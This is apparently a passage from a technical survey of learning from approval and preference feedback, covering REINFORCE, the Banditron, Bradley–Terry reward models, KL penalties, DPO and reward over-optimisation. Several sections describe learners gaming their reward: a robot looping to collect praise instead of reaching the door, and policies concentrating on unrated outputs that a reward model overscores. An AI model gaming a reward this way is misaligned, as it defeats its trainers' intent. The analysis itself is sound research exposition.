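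Those remaining errors keep the element exploring. If it takes the better action only 1% of the time, it moves towards that action about twenty times as fast with λ = 0.05 as with λ = 0. Neville and Stonham cite Barto and Jordan's report that the penalty term helps networks avoid local optima, and Gurney's suggestion that it does so by adding noise.

The theorem allows any approval probabilities, but it requires the input vectors to be linearly independent, so that no input is a weighted sum of the others. The weights can then set each input's score separately. This is much stricter than the perceptron's condition that some linear rule separates the classes. Suppose a log has two yes-or-no features, "tests passed" and "no warnings", plus a constant 1, and the right action is to accept the log only if both features are present. A linear rule can do this, but the four possible logs give four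 vectors of only three numbers each, so the vectors are dependent and the theorem doesn't apply.

Barto and Anderson (1985), in *Structural Learning In Connectionist Systems*, tried the rule on networks, where every element receives the same verdict, which doesn't show how much each one contributed. In their smallest test, one element received the input, and a second received only the first one's output and produced the answer. Correct answers were approved 90% of the time and wrong ones 10%. In all 100 runs, the pair reached 98% of the best possible performance within 1,500 steps. In about half of the runs both elements copied their input, and in the others both reversed it, which gives the same answers.

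A harder test had 64 input patterns and a rule that no single element could represent. A network with 39 weights learned the rule in all 30 runs, after an average of 133,149 steps, or about 2,080 verdicts per pattern. Barto and Anderson had no convergence proof for networks and recognised that learning might be slow. The theorem requires fixed approval probabilities, but the probabilities each element faces change as the other elements learn.

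### The Banditron

When there are more than two possible answers, a learner told "wrong" still doesn't know which of the others is right. *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) adapts the perceptron to this case. Its algorithm, the Banditron, is named after the "bandit" problem, in which a gambler sees only the payout of the slot machine she just played.

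The learner keeps a weight vector for each of K labels, and its best guess ŷ is the label with the highest score. It shows ŷ with probability 1 − q and otherwise shows a label picked uniformly at random, which may be ŷ again. So it shows the best guess with probability P(ŷ) = 1 − q + q/K and each other label with probability q/K. The update, which *Learning Multiclass Classifier Under Noisy Bandit Feedback* (2020) writes out in full, has two steps:

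- Subtract x from the weights of the best guess ŷ, whatever the verdict.
- If the rater approves the label shown, add x/P to that label's weights, where P was the probability of showing it.

With ten labels and q = 0.1, a learner whose best guess is wrong shows the correct label only one time in a hundred, but then it adds 100x to that label's weights. On average it adds x, the same amount a perceptron adds when it sees the correct label. If the best guess is right, the additions and subtractions cancel on average. The learner's update is therefore an unbiased estimate of the perceptron's, but nearly all of the information comes from rare, very large updates.

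These large updates weaken the mistake bound. Suppose some set of weight vectors, with total length 1, scores the correct label above every other by at least γ. Let M be the expected number of rounds in which the best guess is wrong. The progress step of the perceptron proof still works, because the average update is the same, so the expected length of the weights is at least γM. In the growth step, however, each wrong guess now adds (K/q + 1)R² to the expected squared length, where the perceptron's update would add 2R². If we leave out some smaller terms, this gives γM ≤ R√(MK/q), or M ≤ (R/γ)²K/q. The random labels cause up to qT further mistakes in T rounds. The total is lowest at q = (R/γ)√(K/T), where it is

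2(R/γ)√(KT)

With ten labels, R/γ = 10 and a million rounds, this comes to about 63,000 mistakes, and the smaller terms add only about 200. For a perceptron given the correct labels, *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (2019) gives a limit of 2(R/γ)² mistakes, which is 200 here however long training runs.

Good-or-bad feedback slows learning even more when no linear rule fits the data. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the Banditron's regret over T rounds as order T^(2/3), compared with √T when the learner sees the labels. A thousand times as many rounds multiplies the bound by 100 for the Banditron and by about 32 for the perceptron. According to *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification* (2020), a method with √T regret already existed but was impractical, and in 2009 Abernethy and Rakhlin posed finding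 a practical one as an open problem. *Efficient Online Bandit Multiclass Learning with Õ(√T) Regret* (2017) solved that problem.

Later research has reduced the number of extra mistakes a learner makes because it hears only a verdict. *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* considers data where each label has its own linear detector that separates it from all the others. The learner trains one perceptron per label. If a detector fires, the learner shows that label, and a verdict of "wrong" means that the detector should not have fired, so the learner can correct it. If none fires, the learner picks one of the K labels at random, and it takes about K guesses on average to get one right. The number of mistakes is finite and only about K times the perceptron's limit. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm with a finite bound under the weaker margin condition that we used for the Banditron,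 but that bound grows much faster as the margin shrinks.

*The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* shows how much any learner must lose over T rounds when it chooses from H candidate rules and there are K possible labels. Apart from logarithmic factors, the loss is the smaller of H + √T and √(KT log H). With 1,000 rules, 100 labels and a million rounds, these are 2,000 and about 26,000. Over a long enough run, the first expression is the smaller one, so the loss no longer depends on the number of labels.

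### Deriving REINFORCE

Language models can't keep a separate weight vector for every possible output. Williams's REINFORCE algorithm, which he published in full in 1992, works for any policy whose probabilities the learner can differentiate. For a single situation, the average approval is

V(θ) = Σ π(a)R(a)

where the sum runs over all outputs a, and R(a) is the chance that the rater approves a. Only π depends on θ, so ∇V = Σ ∇π(a)R(a). Since ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), we can write this as

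∇V = Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) R(a)

This is the policy gradient formula that Cursor uses. With a yes-or-no rater, the learner samples one output and multiplies ∇ log π(a) by 1 for approval or 0 for disapproval, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The formula doesn't require the derivative of R, so the rater can be a person whose reasons nobody can write down. For the two-action element above, ∇ log π is (y − p)x, and REINFORCE is the same as the reward-penalty rule with λ = 0.

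Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every reward leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so Σ∇π(a) = 0. A good choice of b makes the estimate less noisy. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

If an output consists of many steps, log π is the sum of the logarithms for each step, and REINFORCE multiplies each step's term by the same verdict. Suppose the assistant issues ten commands and only the third affects the result. The updates for the other nine average out to zero over many attempts, but in any single attempt they can be as large as the update for the third. *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm* (2009) notes that such methods provably converge under certain conditions, but often slowly, because their estimates vary so much.

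### Does policy gradient find the best policy?

The cleanest results are for the softmax policy, which gives each action a a number θₐ and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(θₐ). With exact gradients, θₐ changes in proportion to πₐ(Rₐ − V), so actions that do better than the current average become more likely. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the shortfall from the best policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. This isn't guaranteed for gradient ascent in general, which can stop at a poor local optimum when the function, like average approval here, isn't concave in θ.

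The two-action case shows where this rate comes from. Let p be the probability of the better action and Δ the difference in approval rates. For small steps, p grows by about 2ηΔp²(1 − p)² per update. Near p = 1, the shortfall Δ(1 − p) is therefore about 1/(2ηt), so reducing it by another factor of ten takes ten times as many updates. Learning is also slow near p = 0. With η = 1 and Δ = 0.2, a policy that starts at p = 0.01 takes about 250 updates to make the better action common, and one that starts at p = 0.0001 takes about 25,000.

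Convergence can be far slower on tasks with several steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks where the number of updates needed grows at least exponentially with how far ahead the learner must look, even with exact gradients. These theorems also assume a separate parameter for each action in each situation, so they don't cover language models, which share weights across situations.

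A rater's verdicts provide only sampled gradients. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that with a softmax policy and a single situation, the sampled method still reaches the best policy with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. Earlier theory usually required small or shrinking steps. However, the result holds only in the limit, and learning can take extremely long. With two actions approved 90% and 70% of the time, equal starting probabilities and a learning rate of 10, there is a 35% chance that the learner first tries the worse action and wins approval. That update cuts the probability of the better action to about 1 in 22,000, and each further approval of the worse action lowers it again. From this point, the expected number of times the learner tries the better action reaches one only after about 1.9 billion rounds. The theorem still holds because these shrinking chances add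 up to infinity.

The natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, converges much faster than the ordinary policy gradient when gradients are exact. When gradients are estimated from samples, it can make an untried action's probability fall geometrically. The chances of trying that action then add up to a finite number, so the learner may never try it. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, proved that a sampled learner can commit to a worse action in this way.

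The weights also may not settle even when the policy converges. In *Local and Global Optimization Algorithms for Generalized Learning Automata*, Phansalkar and Thathachar showed that REINFORCE performs gradient ascent but can show unbounded behaviour. In the softmax example, the best policy takes the better action with probability exactly 1, which no finite θ can give, so the weights grow forever. They proposed a constrained version that behaves like a local optimiser, and another that adds random noise and converges to the global maximum. Limiting the weights also preserves some exploration. If the difference between two scores can't exceed 5, the less likely action keeps a probability of at least 0.7%.

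### People as live trainers

All these results assume that an action's chance of approval stays the same while the learner improves. But people who train a machine in real time respond late and change their responses as it learns.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER around the habits of human trainers. A trainer watches the learner act and presses a key for good or bad. Because she reacts after a delay, TAMER spreads the credit or blame from each press over the actions of the preceding moments. It fits a function that predicts her feedback for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up the feedback it expects later, because it assumes the trainer has already considered an action's consequences when she judges it. In Tetris, people who did no programming trained learners that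 cleared dozens of lines a game by about the third game. Methods that learned from the game's own score generally needed far more games, though the best of them eventually played much better. TAMER's performance depends on how well the fitted function predicts the trainer's feedback, and no theorem guarantees that it reaches the best policy.

Trainers also judge an action relative to what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people online trained a virtual dog. They gave the same behaviour more positive feedback when the dog had been improving than when it had been getting worse. This is a problem for TAMER because if a trainer stops praising a trick once the dog has learned it, the predicted feedback for that trick falls towards zero, and the learner may stop doing it.

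Their algorithm, COACH, expects praise to fade. It uses the REINFORCE update with the trainer's feedback f in place of the reward:

θ ← θ + η f ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

If f is zero, the policy doesn't change, so the assistant keeps what it has learned when the trainer gives no feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH converges to a local optimum if f on average equals the advantage of the action. The advantage is the expected return from taking the action and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy throughout. If the assistant's current policy is worth 5 in some situation and a new command would raise this to 6, the trainer should give +1. Once the policy always uses that command, she should give 0. The proof, like the baseline, relies on the fact that subtracting the policy's current value doesn't change the average gradient.

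The dog experiment supports part of this condition. It found that people's feedback depends on the dog's earlier behaviour in the right direction, but it didn't show that the size of the feedback matches the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot to do five tasks, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER failed on the tasks that the trainer taught by combining simpler behaviours. These were demonstrations by an expert trainer, so they don't show how often ordinary users' feedback would meet the condition.

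Encouragement causes trouble when a learner treats praise as a reward to accumulate. Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards a door and −0.5 for each step away, and the session ends at the door. When the robot is one step away, finishing earns 1. Stepping back and then forward, over and over, earns

(δ − 0.5)/(1 − δ²)

where δ is the discount factor, the weight that the robot gives to a reward one step later. With δ = 0.9 the loop is worth 2.1, so the robot does better by never reaching the door. The loop beats finishing whenever δ is above about 0.82. If the trainer gave −1 for a step away, the loop would never pay.

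Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked people to train a virtual dog to follow a path. Their feedback often created loops with a net positive reward, so a dog could collect more praise than punishment by leaving the path and returning to it. The experiments suggest that people use praise to mean "that was the right thing to do", but a reward-maximising learner does not interpret it that way.

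Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied the effect on learners that had to reach a goal. Trainers gave more positive than negative feedback, and learners with high discount factors often avoided the goal because reaching it would end the positive feedback. Performance improved when the learner went back to the start after reaching the goal and training continued, since finishing no longer ended its rewards. Setting δ to 0, as TAMER in effect does, also removes the loop. But the trainer must then anticipate all the later consequences of each action, and disapprove of a harmless-looking command if it will break the program an hour later.

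## Learning from comparisons in human-feedback training

Trainers who praise and scold tend to change their standard as the learner improves. Comparing two outputs avoids part of this problem because the rater doesn't have to decide how much praise either one deserves. Raters also find comparing easier than scoring, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* notes. But the usual training methods need a number for each output, so developers have to turn raters' choices into rewards.

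### From choices to rewards

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers output a to output b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Developers fit the reward by maximum likelihood, which means finding the function r that makes the raters' actual choices most probable. This function maximises

Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where the sum runs over all comparisons.

Suppose raters compare two installation scripts, a and b, 100 times and choose a in 75 of the comparisons. The likelihood is highest when σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 0.75, so the estimated difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.23. Under this model, the 25 choices of b are evidence of how close the two scripts are, not errors. If the raters had chosen a all 100 times, the likelihood would keep rising as the difference grew, so the comparisons would show which script is better but not by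 how much.

Developers can also check the model's predictions. If a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time, the difference between a and c is 2 ln 3, so a should beat c 90% of the time. Flipped comparisons, which the next section covers, and mixtures of raters with different tastes can both break this pattern.

Even unlimited comparisons determine only differences in reward. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, an unknown constant is added to the rewards for each prompt, and it can differ between prompts. We can then learn from the data which answer to a question is better, but not whether the assistant does better on that question than on another. In general, there is a separate constant for every group of outputs that no chain of comparisons connects to the rest.

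This matters for language models because raters usually see each output only once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with public arenas that rank chatbots. One arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. A dataset for a reward model often has N outputs and only N/2 comparisons, so no comparison links one pair of outputs to another. Estimating N separate rewards takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons.

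Developers get around this by predicting rewards from features. Suppose r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a vector of d known features and θ holds the weights. A comparison between two scripts then also provides information about other pairs that differ in the same features. If z is the winner's feature vector minus the loser's, one gradient step on the likelihood is

θ ← θ + η(1 − σ(θ·z))z

The preference perceptron also moves its weights along z, but it always takes a full step. Here the step shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the rater's choice. If raters prefer one script to another 75% of the time, the steps in the two directions cancel on average when the model also predicts 75%.

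### How fast the estimate improves

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of this estimate. They assume that the true reward is linear in the features and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. With high probability, the error after n comparisons is then at most a constant times

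κ√(d/n)

The error here is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs the raters compared. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons makes the bound ten times smaller.

In the proof, the factor κ equals 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ), where Δ is the largest possible difference in reward. This is about 9.5 when Δ = 2 and about 57 when Δ = 4. Raising Δ from 2 to 4 therefore takes about 35 times as many comparisons for the same bound.

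The range matters because one-sided comparisons provide little information. An output whose reward is 6.9 higher than its rival's wins 999 times in 1,000, and one whose reward is 9.2 higher wins 9,999 times in 10,000. In 100 comparisons, either output would probably win every time, so the raters' choices would not show which gap was larger. Sun and colleagues' analysis likewise favours comparing outputs that are relatively close in reward.

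Later work has reduced the number of comparisons needed when the range is wide. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces κ with √κ, apart from logarithmic factors. Increasing Δ from 2 to 4 then multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 6 instead of 35.

Raters sometimes rank several outputs at once, as they did for InstructGPT. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four outputs gave six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method converges, and that a second method, which treats the ranking as a whole, does too. The second method treats the rater as if they picked the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on. With enough data, its estimates vary less than those of the pairwise method.

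### When the highest estimate is wrong

A reward estimate that is accurate on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose outputs a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. We fix b's reward at 0 and limit the other estimates to between −2 and 2. Raters compare a with b thousands of times but c with b only once. Output c wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If it wins, the likelihood increases with r(c), so the estimate of r(c) is 2, the highest value allowed. A policy that maximises the estimated reward will then always produce c, whose true reward is 2 lower than a's, no matter how many more times raters compare a with b.

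Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises the estimated reward can perform poorly however large the dataset is. They construct a problem with four outputs where this policy's average loss is at least 0.1 for every dataset size n above 1. On the same problem, the loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks like 1/√n.

The pessimistic learner considers every weight vector that is reasonably consistent with the data. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these vectors gives it and picks the policy with the highest score. In our example, one win is consistent with a low reward for c, so c gets a low score. Thousands of comparisons support a reward near 1 for a, so the learner picks a.

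The pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times κΛ√(d/n), where Λ is small if the data cover the best policy's outputs well. The data don't have to cover bad outputs. The same bound holds for the shortfall from any other policy, so if the data miss the best policy, the learner still does nearly as well as the best policy they cover. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on Λ√(d/n) by more than a constant factor in general.

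Coverage must be measured relative to a reference output. If two outputs have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them reveals nothing about the weight on the first feature. But that weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it doesn't affect the choice. Without a reference, Λ could be arbitrarily large even though the data determine which output is better.

This method is hard to apply to a neural network because it requires searching all the networks that fit the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalizing the learner for moving away from the starting policy serves a similar purpose, since it keeps the learner near outputs that the data cover.

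### The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation

The first section gave the best policy under a KL penalty without a proof. For one prompt, the policy π maximises

V(π) = Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Let π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) gives

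V(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the best policy, and any other policy π falls short by β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The penalty depends on how likely an output was at the start, which is only a rough guide to whether anyone rated it. Suppose an output has a starting probability of 0.001 and no rater has seen it. Every output is really worth 0, but the reward model gives this one a score of 2 and all the others 0. Its final probability is

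0.001e^(2/β) / (0.001e^(2/β) + 0.999)

This probability is about 0.7% when β = 1, 5% when β = 0.5, and 96% when β = 0.2. Such gaps are common. If raters compare 500 pairs sampled from the starting policy, there is a 37% chance that they never see this output.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to avoid training a separate reward model. The difference between two rewards is

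r(a) − r(b) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π*(b)/π_ref(b))

because log Z cancels. Developers replace π* with the policy they are training, put this difference into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, and adjust the policy to make the raters' choices most probable. If the policy class contains π*, and unlimited comparisons cover every output, this gives the same policy as fitting a reward and then optimising it.

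DPO can change the policy by a very large factor. Suppose raters prefer a to b 75% of the time and β = 0.1. To match this, DPO has to multiply the ratio of a's probability to b's by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If raters compare the pair only once, the data show a unanimous choice, so the likelihood keeps rising as the ratio grows. Then only parameters shared between outputs, or stopping training, limit the change.

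DPO doesn't remove the coverage problem either. If a and b both start at 10%, a policy that cuts a to 5% and b to less than one in a million can have the same ratio of a to b, and so the same likelihood, as a policy that makes a more common. The 15% taken from a and b goes to outputs that nobody compared.

### Collecting new comparisons during training

Several recent papers study learners that keep asking raters about new outputs. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, raters compare an output from the current policy with one from the starting policy in each round. The learner then refits the reward and moves to the policy that maximizes estimated reward minus the KL penalty, without pessimism or an exploration bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward function is on a finite list of candidates, total regret after T rounds grows only like log T. Without a KL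 penalty, the usual lower bound grows like √T.

The difference comes from the shortfall, β · KL(π ‖ π*). When π is close to π*, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the rewards. If that error shrinks like 1/√t, the regret in round t shrinks like 1/t, and over T rounds these terms add up to about log T.

This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' example, because the policy there had no KL penalty. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty prevents the best policy from making any output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the starting policy. Samples from the starting policy therefore cover every policy that could be best.

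But this protection disappears quickly as β falls. For a fixed dataset sampled from the starting policy, the theorem asks for about

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate rewards, ε the allowed shortfall and δ the chance of failure. With N = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 12,000 comparisons at β = 1 and about 8 trillion at β = 0.1. The paper's simulations used β = 1 and six possible outputs. Greedy sampling had slightly more regret there than methods that add an exploration bonus.

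*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO with a fresh batch of comparisons sampled from the current policy in each round. The first batch gives a rough estimate of the target policy. The updated policy then produces outputs like the target's more often, so the next batch is more informative. If the batches are large enough, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches a limit that depends on the batch size. According to the paper, standard implementations typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

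Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, and let ρ be the maximum distance between their weights. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with ρ. To get within ε of the target weights, a learner with a fixed dataset from the starting policy needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons. Learning on-policy takes about the larger of ρ²/ε² and C log(ρ/ε). With C = 1,000, ρ = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons with the fixed dataset and 3,700 on-policy, before constants and factors that depend on the number of features.

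The proof assumes that the policy is a softmax of a linear function of fixed features, that the target policy belongs to this class, and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It also sets β to about 1/ρ, which keeps the rewards bounded. If the feedback follows some other standard, the learner converges to that standard instead. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with language models, on-policy DPO beat DPO on a fixed dataset and improved steadily over the rounds.

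Kim and colleagues also show that repeated training can weaken the KL penalty. Some methods penalize each round's policy for moving away from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. If training reaches the optimum in every round, K rounds give a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(Kr/β). Ten rounds with β = 1 then have the same effect as one round with β = 0.1, and further rounds push nearly all the probability onto the highest-scoring output.

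Another of their methods draws half its samples from a distribution that developers calculate in advance to make comparisons as informative as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. However, developers would have to solve a separate design problem for every prompt.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues study tasks with many steps, where a learner can't simply choose which situations to show the rater. Methods that look for the most uncertain pair of policies have good guarantees but are computationally intractable. The paper's learner instead draws a random reward function centred on its current estimate, with more variation where it has less data. It trains a policy for that reward, and a rater compares one attempt by this policy with one by the previous policy. Total regret over T rounds is at most of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors.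 With d = 10, κ = 10 and a million rounds, this bound averages about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is linear in known features and that the reinforcement learning algorithm reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward it receives. The second assumption is strong for policy gradient methods, which can take exponentially long on some multi-step tasks, as the previous section described. Collecting the comparisons also takes a lot of human effort in practice. A second version of the algorithm collects attempts in batches and asks only about the most informative pairs. In experiments, it performed about as well with far fewer comparisons.

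Most of these results assume that a logistic curve links reward to choice. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) assumes only a smooth, symmetric curve on which a larger reward difference gives a higher chance of winning. Its learner shifts all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction. Raters then compare a batch of outputs from the old policy with a batch from the shifted one, and repeat this N times with new batches. If most verdicts favour the shifted policy, the learner moves in that direction; otherwise it moves the opposite way.

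The comparisons use batches because a policy can win most comparisons of single outputs and still have the lower average reward. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 5 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. The second earns 2 on average, but a rater who always prefers the better output would choose the first 60% of the time. With batches of 100, she would nearly always choose the second, if she can judge a batch by its average reward.

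Zhang and Ying bound the average slope of the expected return by about

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/N^(1/4) + √ε_D)

where d is now the number of policy parameters, H the length of the task and T the number of updates. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many comparisons per update. The last term comes from differences that raters can't detect from batches of D outputs, and it shrinks only like 1/D^(1/4). For a policy with a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000, so the bound is far too large to be useful. Even a slope of zero could mean only a local optimum.

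### From linear rewards to language models

The strongest results above depend on conditions that language models don't meet, or that nobody can check for them.

| | In the theorems | In language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Linear in fixed features, or on a finite list that includes the truth | A neural network, usually with features that also change |
| Fitting | Finds the maximum of the likelihood | Takes gradient steps and may stop elsewhere |
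| Coverage | A finite number that enters the bound | Too many possible outputs to calculate it |
| Choices | Usually follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly | Follow an unknown rule that can vary between people |

Zhu and colleagues extend their estimation bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but part of the error bound remains no matter how many comparisons are used, and in 2023 they left open how to remove it. Sun and colleagues have since proved a bound for neural networks that goes to zero as comparisons increase, though for a different measure of error. Their bound covers a network that predicts rewards from a fixed embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes for each output, and it requires training to come close to the global optimum.

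This bound shrinks extremely slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error in the predicted choice probabilities falls like n^(−s/(s+d)), where d is the length of the embedding and s depends on how smooth and regular the reward is. If s = 2 and d = 2,000, a million times as much data reduces the bound by only about 1.4%. Reward models may learn much faster in practice, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

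Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to rank outputs in the right order. This would allow developers to train an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an output won or lost its comparison. They report that such classifiers performed well in a study with more than 12,000 training runs.

Scores that rank the outputs correctly are enough if the assistant just picks the highest-scoring of several samples. With a KL penalty, the sizes of the score differences also matter, because they determine how far the policy shifts towards the better output.

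The guarantee for ranking is also demanding. With one choice of its constants, it shows that a model orders slightly under 70% of pairs correctly if the model agrees with 99.5% of the raters' choices and the raters are right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair. Raters who compare outputs of similar value won't be that accurate.

### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if the model's average error is low enough for a given data distribution, regret must be low too. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions where a policy that is optimal for the reward model has high regret. Similar problems remain when developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting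 point.

The positive result relies on every output having some chance of appearing in the data. If each output has a probability of at least m and the average error is e, no single error can exceed e/m. A policy that maximises the estimate then loses at most 2e/m. With m = 0.001, keeping this bound at 0.1 requires an average error of 0.00005. A language model has so many possible outputs that m is practically zero, so the bound becomes useless.

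The unrated output with a score of 2 shows how the guarantee fails. On test data from the starting policy, the reward model's average error is only 0.002, yet with β = 0.2 the trained policy produces this output 96% of the time. This does not lower the true reward, because all the outputs are equally good. If this output's true reward were −3, the average error would still be only 0.005, but the trained policy's average true reward would fall to about −2.9.

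A KL penalty helps if its weight β is large. With scores between 0 and 1, the policy's average error is at most e^(1/β) times the average error under the starting policy. At β = 1, an average error of 0.001 can grow to 0.0027. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the bound is about 22 and rules nothing out, since the error can't exceed 1.

### Measured over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the over-optimisation experiments that the first section mentioned. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they picked the best of many samples by a smaller model's score, the gain in the large model's score closely followed

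d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at d = a/b. The best policy therefore uses a quarter of the KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty raised the smaller model's score at a given distance from the start, but it didn't measurably improve the large model's score.

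These reward models are small by today's standards, so the fitted constants may not apply to current systems. The experiment also left out the ways people misjudge outputs, because another model supplied all the choices.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes the most basic cause of over-optimisation. Suppose an output's score is its true reward plus independent noise, r = r* + z. Selecting outputs with high scores then partly selects for noise that happened to be high. If the true reward and the noise are both normal with the same variance, an output that scores 4 above average has an expected true reward only 2 above average.

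Independent noise makes optimisation less efficient, but it doesn't explain why true reward eventually falls. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r*/β) · exp(z/β). If the error z is independent of the true reward r* among the outputs of the starting policy π_ref, and the average of exp(z/β) is finite, the factor exp(z/β) doesn't change the distribution of true rewards. The policy then gets as much true reward as it would with a perfect reward model, though it moves further from the starting policy. One possible cause of the fall is that the reward model overestimates bad outputs the most, which can easily happen where raters have seen few examples.

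*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* compared the errors of reward models with the regret of policies trained on them. It found that accuracy, the share of comparisons a model predicts correctly, is not always enough to reveal over-optimisation. Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but the policy may come to depend on a single output whose predicted reward has a very large error.

An accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are reward models with those accuracies where the first raises true reward much more slowly than the second. The slow model gives the starting policy's outputs nearly equal scores, and the softmax policy gradient scales each action's update by how far its reward is from the average. If two outputs score 0.50 and 0.51, learning starts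 100 times more slowly than with scores of 0 and 1, even if the order is correct. GRPO removes this difference by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but the division also magnifies any noise in nearly equal scores.

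## Random rater errors

Raters sometimes reject good outputs and approve bad ones. Suppose these errors are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is truly good. The rater then approves a fixed share of the good outputs, the true positive rate (TPR), and a fixed share of the bad ones, the false positive rate (FPR). A policy that produces a good output with probability g has an expected approval of TPR·g + FPR·(1 − g). Rearranging this gives

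expected approval = FPR + J·g

where J = TPR − FPR is the Youden index, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests.

Suppose TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.3, so J is 0.5. A policy that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.60, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.65. The better policy still gets more reward, but the gap is half what it would be with an error-free rater, so telling which policy is better takes about four times as many verdicts.

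J has to be positive for training to favour the better policy. If the rates were swapped, with TPR at 0.3 and FPR at 0.8, the better policy would earn 0.45 and the worse one 0.50, so training would favour the worse one. If J is zero, every policy earns the same reward.

With a KL penalty, even errors that preserve the order of the outputs have a permanent effect, because they shrink the differences in approval but not the penalty. The best policy raises the odds of a good output by a factor of exp(J/β). If half of the starting policy's outputs are good and β = 0.2, the best policy produces 99.3% good outputs with an error-free rater and 92.4% with a rater whose J is 0.5. Developers who know J can undo this effect by multiplying β by J.

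J also has to be the same everywhere. Suppose FPR is always 0.1, but J is 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones. One policy succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, and another on 80% and 60%. If half the tasks are easy, the second policy succeeds more often than the first (70% versus 65%) but is approved less often (48% versus 50%). The rates also must not vary between outputs for the same task, or a policy can learn to produce the kind of bad output that the rater tends to approve, as the next section discusses.

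### Correcting for known error rates

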